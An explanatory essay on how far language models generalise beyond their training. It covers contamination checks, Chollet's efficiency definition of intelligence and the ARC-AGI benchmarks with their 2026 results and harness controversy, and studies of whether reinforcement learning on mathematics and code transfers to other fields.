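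On this account, pretraining is a form of Caruana's multitask learning in which nobody has to list the tasks. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, took this approach much further with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. They described a task in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and left the model's weights unchanged. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat the best systems fine-tuned for the task that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 was much weaker at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

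Some tests used invented material. After reading that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other". The word could not have appeared with that meaning in training, so the model must have taken the meaning from the prompt. However, the test included only a handful of such words, and the task itself, using a new verb in a sentence, is common in text.

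Wei and colleagues at Google (2021) extended the approach with instruction tuning. They took a pretrained model with 137 billion weights and fine-tuned it on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions in plain English. To test it on one type of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they left every dataset of that type out of the fine-tuning. When both models were given only an instruction, the resulting model did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For models with 8 billion weights or fewer, the same fine-tuning worsened performance on the omitted types. Wei and colleagues suggested that the practised tasks had used up the small models' capacity. This resembles the conflict over hidden units in Caruana's networks.

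### How new the tasks were

Some researchers take these results to show that pretraining on a very broad collection of text produces features and procedures useful for tasks the collection does not contain. Others think the collection is so broad that it contains nearly every task people think of testing. A model that translates after reading thousands of translations has generalised to new sentences, but it has not transferred anything to a new task.

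Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, wrote in a footnote that they chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. Radford and colleagues' explanation of GPT-2 fits the second reading better, because they wrote that the model learned tasks from demonstrations in its training text.

The most common check is for contamination, meaning test material that also appears in the training data. Brown and colleagues had meant to remove such material before training, but a programming error left some of it in. Training GPT-3 again would have cost too much, so they flagged every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and measured the model again on the rest. This flagged more than half the examples on a quarter of the tests, but in most cases the score barely changed. On one test of everyday physical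 reasoning, accuracy fell by 3 points without the flagged examples. It fell by a similar amount for a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise, so the flagged examples may simply have been easier.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 owed most of its scores to memorised answers, although a search for matching runs of words would miss paraphrased questions. It does not answer the larger question, because deleting every test question from the training data could still leave thousands of others of the same kind.

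*Task Contamination* (2023) examines this second kind of familiarity by comparing several generations of models on older and newer tests. It reports that on classification tasks that could not have been in their training data, models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The table gives some of its results for OpenAI's models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

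| Test | Most common answer | Original GPT-3 | A later version (davinci-002) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 52.7% | 50.5% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 50.5% | 51.7% | 79.0% | 84.4% |
| Which cause or effect is likelier? (COPA) | 55.0% | 47.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 50.9% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 90.1% |

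The jump between the original GPT-3 and the later version fits the sceptical reading, because OpenAI might have trained the later models on examples of these tasks, but it fits instruction tuning equally well. The low starting scores also depend on how the model was tested. Brown and colleagues had reported 92% for GPT-3 on the test of causes and effects, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. *Task Contamination* reports 47% for the same model and test, so some of the later improvement may be in responding to a particular form of prompt.

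More recent studies trace models' answers to their training data. Ruis and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 80 questions. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but seldom the answers to mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For mathematical questions, they tended to show the method, as a formula or code, and the same documents were influential for many questions of the same type. Xinyi Wang and colleagues (2025) took models whose training data are public and compared their output with how often related phrases appeared together in the data. The match was closest for factual questions and much weaker for translation and mathematics.

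Both studies are evidence against the idea that language models mostly look up stored answers, at least outside factual recall. They show that a model can apply a procedure it has read to numbers it has not seen, but not that it can do a kind of task its training data lacked, since a document that shows how to calculate a slope already provides practice at calculating slopes. Both studies also used fairly small models, and developers rarely publish the training data of the largest ones.

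A direct test would be to remove every demonstration of one type of task from the pretraining data, train the model again and compare the two versions on that task. Wei and colleagues removed task types only from the fine-tuning stage, so the web text used in pretraining could still have contained examples of all of them. Removing a task type from pretraining is expensive, and it is hard to find every passage that demonstrates, say, summarising. Researchers can more easily control later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, because they choose the problems themselves.

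## Skill at a task and the ability to learn new tasks

It is hard to establish what a language model has already practised, so one alternative is to invent tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen and measure how quickly it learns them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test of this kind before language models could do much. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to the custom of judging progress in AI by victories at board games and video games.

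1. A developer can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enough training data.
2. Skill bought in this way need not come with any ability to handle tasks the developer did not foresee.
3. So skill at a known task does not show that a system has that ability.
4. General intelligence consists largely in that ability.
5. So a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it received.

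Deep Blue's skill came mostly from built-in knowledge. Chollet imagined the opposite extreme, a table that stores a good action for each of a vast number of game situations. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, the table could master almost any video game, but it would learn nothing useful for the next one. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 was a real example. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

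Step 3 may seem odd because a person who plays chess well probably learns other things well too. Chollet explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it within one lifetime, using abilities that also help with other tasks. A machine can reach the same level in a way no person could.

The argument shows that skill alone is not enough evidence of a broader ability, but it does not rule out that more data could produce one. Training on web text gave GPT-3 some capacity to follow new instructions and use invented words, a capacity Chollet's table would not have.

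### What the definition measures

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope. He recommends tasks that people can learn, because no method does well on every possible problem. Simplified, the contribution of each task is

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and the skill is the level the system reaches on it. Chollet averages over the tasks in the scope and the courses of training the system might go through. He defines the other three quantities in terms of the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task.

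- **Priors** are the share of that program's information that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training supplies and the system did not yet have. If a slow learner fails to absorb a lesson, the same lesson counts again when it is repeated.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the information still missing after one combines the initial system with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

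Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and the system already contains 200 of them, so its priors are 0.2. Training supplies another 500 bits, and the remaining 300 make the generalisation difficulty 0.3. If the system learns everything the first time it sees it, its experience is 0.5, and the fraction, difficulty divided by priors plus experience, is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A system that has to see everything twice has an experience of 1.0, and its fraction falls to 0.25 even if it reaches the same skill.

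Under Chollet's definition, a system earns no credit for a task if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works in the test. He uses three points on a line to illustrate a task that does earn credit. The training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true", and a very short rule that fits them is "true if greater than 0". That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is "true", but a longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Learning theorists who explain the success of neural networks by a preference for simple rules are therefore mostly studying cases that carry little weight in Chollet's formula.

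### Objections to the definition

Measuring a system's prior knowledge is the most serious practical difficulty. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program for a task, and Chollet conceded that a full measurement would usually be impractical. He advised comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. A language model trained on much of the web does not start with the same knowledge as a person, and nobody knows how much of a given solution it already learned in pretraining.

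The choice of tasks is also open to dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that a test built from one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. One weakness Chollet listed in his test was the lack of evidence that it predicts anything else. He expected it to be predictive because people's scores on similar intelligence tests are predictive. But his own argument about chess gives a reason to doubt this, since a machine may have one ability without the others that accompany it in people.

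A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays may not care whether the program learned from a thousand images or a billion, if training is cheap. Chollet agreed that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Efficient learning matters when examples are scarce, when mistakes made while learning are dangerous, or when nobody knows the task in advance. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

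### Solving a small puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle demonstrates an unstated rule through pairs of input and output grids, about three on average. The solver then receives a new input grid and must construct the output grid, with the right size and every cell correct. The puzzles are meant to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that agents have goals, and the ability to count small numbers and recognise simple shapes.

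In the following invented puzzle, 0 stands for an empty cell and the other numbers stand for colours. Each line of the table shows one row of each grid.

| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 6 6 0 5 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 4 | 0 0 3 3 | 6 6 0 5 |
| 0 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 4 | 0 0 3 3 | 0 0 0 0 |

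1. If touching cells of one colour form an object, each input has two objects and each output has one. The remaining object keeps its place and shape.
2. The upper object remains in the first example and the lower one in the second, so position does not decide which stays. In both examples, the larger object stays.
3. The larger object takes the colour of the one that disappears.
4. In the test, the larger object is the block of four 6s and the smaller one is the pair of 5s. The answer is a block of four 5s in the top left corner, with every other cell empty.

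The examples also fit the rule that a *single cell* gives its colour to the other object, but that rule provides no answer here because the smaller object has two cells. The solver therefore needs an inductive bias towards "smaller" over "single", and the designers rely on people sharing it.

### Three versions of the test

Chollet designed the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, so that programs could not solve it by recalling stored answers. It had 1,000 puzzles, nearly all with their own rule, and he kept 200 of them private. He warned that it might still have shortcuts, and the program that won the first competition, in 2020, used one. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each puzzle before the network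 answers.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was harder to solve by trying many combinations because its puzzles required several steps of reasoning. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that, to make sure the puzzles were fair to people, the benchmark's designers required at least two people to solve each one within two attempts. Machines also get two attempts at each of 120 unpublished puzzles.

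Developers could prepare models for both versions by training them on large numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains how this could happen without any leak of the private set. A developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that some form of this practice did happen, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the standard ARC colour codes. This is good evidence that the model's training had included ARC data, but it does not show how much practice the model had.

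The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To make practice less useful, the designers published only 25 easier games and made the 110 private ones different from them.

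The score for a level is found by dividing the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the machine needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions and the machine 20, the machine scores 25%, and if it took 100, it scores 1%. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average person scores less than 100%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average for the people who tried the public games at 48%.

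### How the scores rose

On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% of the puzzles in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% by the foundation's revised figures. Alberto's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It scored 62.7% in one software set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

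The foundation reports the cost of each result because a program can often score higher by using more computing. In 2025, ARC Prize put the cost of the winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists other systems that scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle and 54% at $30, and finds that the costs of similarly accurate systems could differ more than a thousandfold. On the 55 private games used to test Astra, the run that scored 62.7% cost about $475 a game and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342. The people in the foundation's study received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

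These costs exclude training, so they are a limited measure of learning ability. Someone who has practised a million similar puzzles will need less time to solve the next one. A falling cost per puzzle could therefore come from better reasoning or from more practice.

### Why Astra has two scores

A model plays a game through a surrounding program, called a harness, which gives it each new grid, passes its actions to the game and determines what it can remember. In July 2026 OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest part of a conversation once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

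ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for retaining reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores and average cost per game at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
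|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Since a run with no reasoning effort should produce little reasoning to retain, much of the gain probably comes from a better record of the game so far. The 99.9% is the highest of six scores, but the lowest is only about three points below it.

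Whether this help is fair depends on what the harness adds. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet's answer was to exclude harnesses that contain knowledge of the test and allow general settings available to every customer. The foundation had already seen a harness of the first kind, which researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. That harness supplied a strategy that worked only in some games, whereas Astra's adapter supplies memory. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it is odd to compare them with a model that is not allowed to.

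The Standard harness is still better for comparing models, because each company's adapter may help by a different amount. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, later claimed a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. If that run used the public games, the score is weak evidence, because the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

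### Better learning or better preparation

Stored answers or luck can't easily explain Astra's result, because the games were private and the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. It also wrote compact notes on each game's objects and rules, and used them to plan ahead. At least in games of this kind, Astra showed the ability to learn new tasks, which the test was built to isolate.

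Practice on similar games could still have contributed. The action count measures only the experience a model gains during the test, which is one part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. It leaves out the priors, including everything the model learned in training. A model trained on a million invented grid games might infer a new game's rules in very few actions and appear highly efficient, despite its enormous total experience.

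Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network, with 75 million weights, that the company trained entirely on ARC data. Cognizant reports that the network solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. Specialised training can therefore produce a high score on the first version without broad ability, and the resulting skill carries over only partly to harder puzzles in the same format.

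The best independent evidence on ARC-AGI-3 concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's rise to 30.2% to better reasoning. But The Decoder also reports results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and only tied with two other models. Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanisms but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre. His results cannot establish what Anthropic trained on, and a poor result on one game may have other causes.

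The two readings are compatible, since practice on many invented games could teach a model a general way to explore new ones. It is harder to tell how far that skill extends beyond grid games. Researchers could learn more by running models from before March 2026 with the Provider Adapter. If their scores also rose sharply, the early failures were largely due to memory. If not, later training explains the improvement, and researchers would need games in a format unknown to developers to test whether that training had taught skills that apply outside this genre.

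ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also admits that it was wrong to expect people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and a program can check their answers exactly. Astra's success leaves that claim largely untested, because each game clearly signals when the player has completed a level.

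## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other work

Most paid work has no signal of success as clear as completing a level in ARC-AGI-3. An expert may need hours to judge whether a legal opinion is sound, and another expert may disagree. Since 2025, much of the debate about generalisation has been over whether training a model with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check also makes it better at work that no program can check.

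In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two questions. The first is where, beyond mathematics and code, people can automatically grade answers to hard problems. The second is how much improvement in the graded fields will carry over to other tasks. Only the second is about transfer, but people sometimes cite progress in automatic grading as evidence of transfer.

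### Why developers train on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and a model may make millions. Human graders are slow and expensive, and harder tasks need more specialised ones. If a program does the grading, the main limit on training is computing power, which the largest developers have plenty of. Companies also earn money from coding tools and employ many people who can judge them.

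Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer that is hard to check. A chemical reaction either produces a certain substance or does not, but finding out requires an experiment. A request for a poem that follows set constraints has no single right answer, but checking whether a poem meets them is fairly easy.

Developers also use language models as graders. A model can grade almost any kind of work, including a legal analysis, and judging work is often easier than producing it. But nobody can guarantee that the grades reflect what an expert would value, so developers have to test this for each kind of problem.

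### How a reward changes the model

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, one round of training works roughly as follows.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure calculates how far each reward is above or below the average for that problem, as (reward − average) / standard deviation.
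4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The adjusted model attempts new problems.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 1 is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too fast. Under a common setting, the procedure stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a fifth, for example from 30% to 36%.

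Every token in an attempt gets the same score, because the checker grades only the final answer. Training therefore strengthens whatever tends to appear in successful attempts. Some of this is specific to mathematics, such as a useful identity. Toner thinks models have also learned to notice a mistake and go back, and to break a problem into parts, habits that should be useful in many fields.

### Gains inside and outside the training domain

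*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured how this training affects work in other fields. It compared 18 open models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with their base models, the versions from before this training. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes questions on medicine, law and finance.

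On average, the trained models were 2.9 percentage points more accurate than their base models in the domains they had trained on, and 3.2 points less accurate elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training domains, but eight also got worse inside them. Different teams had trained the models on different data, and two of the models had been trained for chat or for following instructions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on checkable problems.

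Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. One model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing would get about a third right. The grading program probably failed to recognise most of the model's answers, so the scores reveal little about its knowledge of medicine.

Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model three times, each time on 40,000 problems from a single domain.

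| Training domain | Effect on mathematics | Effect on code | Effect on knowledge-intensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better | Better | Worse |
| Code | No clear gain | Better | Worse |
| Knowledge-intensive reasoning | Better | Little change | Worse |

Training on mathematics raised accuracy by 3.1 points in mathematics and lowered it by 1.8 points across the other two domains together. A different training algorithm gave similar results. But when Hu and colleagues started from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and by 1.4 points in the other domains. They count this as the same weakness, because the gain in mathematics was again about 5 points larger than the change elsewhere. That gap shows that the benefit was mostly confined to mathematics, but the Llama model still improved in the other domains.

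The choice of starting model may explain the difference. The 1.5-billion-weight model had already learned to write out long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, while the Llama model had not. If the broadest benefit of reinforcement learning is the habit of working step by step, the 1.5-billion-weight model already had most of that habit, and further training could mostly add skills specific to mathematics.

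Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over where the reasoning follows similar patterns. Mathematics and code both proceed by definite steps in exact notation, whereas a legal question may require someone to weigh conflicting evidence in a long document. This explanation resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's view that practice carries over through identical elements, and it has the same weakness if people judge the similarity only after seeing the result. It fits the bottom row of the table particularly poorly, because training on law, medicine and similar subjects improved mathematics but made the model worse at those subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning, which could explain the gain in mathematics but not the decline in the subjects the model was trained on.

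### Training only on hard mathematics

Some subjects may instead improve after almost any training of this kind because the model learned so much about them in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, support this using GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which here means predicting what code will do. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each domain separately, then on all six sets together.

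Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training problems from the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the first three subjects are more common in Qwen's pretraining data. This would also explain why Hu and colleagues' model got better at mathematics after training on law and medicine. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because Cheng and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data.

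The difficulty of the training problems mattered as well as their subject. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones.

| Test | Mixed mathematics | Mostly hard mathematics | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8% | 78.6% | +2.8 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 52.1% | 58.4% | +6.3 |
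| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 15.8% | 21.7% | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 82.3% | 73.1% | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 11.1% | 10.7% | −0.4 |
| HiTab (easier questions about tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder questions about tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% | +3.5 |

The two copies differ only in the mathematics problems used to train them, so the table compares two kinds of training rather than a trained model with an untrained one. The two results on tests about tables are weak evidence, because each test had about 200 questions and a 3-point difference is only about 6 questions. The drop on HumanEval is more convincing. Accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps of training on the hard problems, and the table gives the best score from before or after the collapse. Training only on competition problems could therefore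 make a model less reliable at writing simple programs.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Developers could thus largely avoid negative transfer where they could include checkable problems from the affected field. Other researchers had trained Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model, on mathematics without logic puzzles. It scored 47.5% on AIME, compared with 34.9% for the GURU model of the same size, but on a logic puzzle about who lives in which house it scored 0.5%, compared with GURU's 45.2%. The puzzle gives partial credit, so a score that close to zero may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

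*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), a news article about GURU from MBZUAI, the university where Cheng was a research intern, makes a stronger claim. It describes what people call reasoning in AI as a collection of domain-specific skills rather than one transferable ability. The results for logic and tables fit this description, but mathematics, code and science clearly helped one another.

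### Whether training creates ability or draws it out

If gains in mathematics come mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning may not be teaching the model any new mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in a single attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

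1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 80% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only one of the two.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for mathematics, code and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

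A model can reach the right number by luck despite faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had given at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is less likely to work for code because a program has to pass a series of tests.

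They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The way the model is rewarded helps explain this. It learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, while each success on another problem makes it more likely to use the approach that worked there.

Practice on one problem also changes the model's chances on others, so that arithmetic does not set a permanent limit. A problem that is out of reach at first may become solvable after training on slightly easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

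Cheng and colleagues reproduced the crossing on AIME at 7 billion weights, where the base model overtook the trained model at 64 attempts. At 32 billion weights, the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On the house puzzle, the trained models of both sizes solved problems that their base models did not solve within the number of attempts tested. Sampling more varied answers from the trained models also improved their scores at large *k*, so some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may come from the sampling method.

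These results fit the view that training mostly draws out existing skill in mathematics but can add skill where the base model has little. For many purposes, this distinction matters less than it seems. A user who cannot check 256 answers benefits from a model that is right the first time. In a ten-step task, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.1% to 60%, which would look like a new ability to anyone who saw only the result.

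A habit that mathematics training draws out, such as checking one's work, might also help in law. But if the training adds nothing beyond such habits, it cannot give a model legal knowledge that the model did not learn in pretraining.

### Rewards compared with imitation

The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two on tasks whose rules they could change. They used a Llama model with 11 billion weights that accepts both text and images.

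In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

| Test under changed rules | Before the training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
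|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation described in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures count individual steps, not completed routes. The fall to 1.3% suggests that the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions despite an instruction in the prompt to stop. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the exact words of the answer, and in training those words had always been compass directions. Still, Chu and colleagues needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because without it the model's output was too disorderly for reinforcement learning to work.

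The title claims more than the experiment supports. Chu and colleagues tested a distribution shift by changing the rules of a familiar task, but did not test whether practice with cards improves medical or legal work. The results of imitation also depend on the quality of the examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better but proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

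Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, could extend the range of problems the model solves. This is compatible with Chu and colleagues' results, because the stronger model can supply methods that the weaker one would never have found, and the weaker one may still apply them too rigidly when the rules change.

### Small models and frontier systems

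All the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and most belong to the Qwen and Llama families. Qwen may be a special case, because Cheng and colleagues describe studies in which Qwen models got much better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, while other families benefited much less. In an experiment on Qwen, almost any training can therefore appear to help with mathematics.

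The evidence on model size is mixed. Cheng and colleagues saw similar transfer results at 7 and 32 billion weights, although the larger model did better in the test with many attempts. Hu and colleagues found that gains inside the training domain grew faster with size than gains outside it. Neither result is strong evidence about models far larger than 32 billion weights. Wei and colleagues found that the same instruction-tuning procedure harmed small models and helped a large one.

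Frontier developers also train on many kinds of problem at once, so single-domain experiments do not resemble their methods. The experiments show that negative transfer can happen and that mathematics scores alone are a poor guide to other abilities, but the sizes of the gains and losses should not be applied to current frontier systems. A developer could measure the effect on one of those systems directly by comparing versions trained with and without mathematics and code, though this would be expensive.

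### The case for broad gains

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, argued that gains from training on mathematics and code would spread to other work in his 2025 Interconnects essay, *Why reasoning models will generalize*. A language model produces one token at a time, so writing out its working lets it spend more computation on a hard problem and keep intermediate results available. Lambert considers this the natural way for such a model to reason, whatever the subject. He therefore expects training that improves the working, or teaches the model to spend more effort on harder problems, to help in many fields.

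Lambert predicted that within three years reasoning models would be superhuman at mathematics and code, and clearly better than earlier models in many fields where no program can check the answer. He expected them to cost more to run and not to be the best choice for everything. As early evidence, he cited DeepSeek-R1, a model known for mathematics, which ranked near the top of leaderboards for creative writing and humour. The leaderboards compared it with other companies' models, not with a version of itself that lacked the mathematics training.

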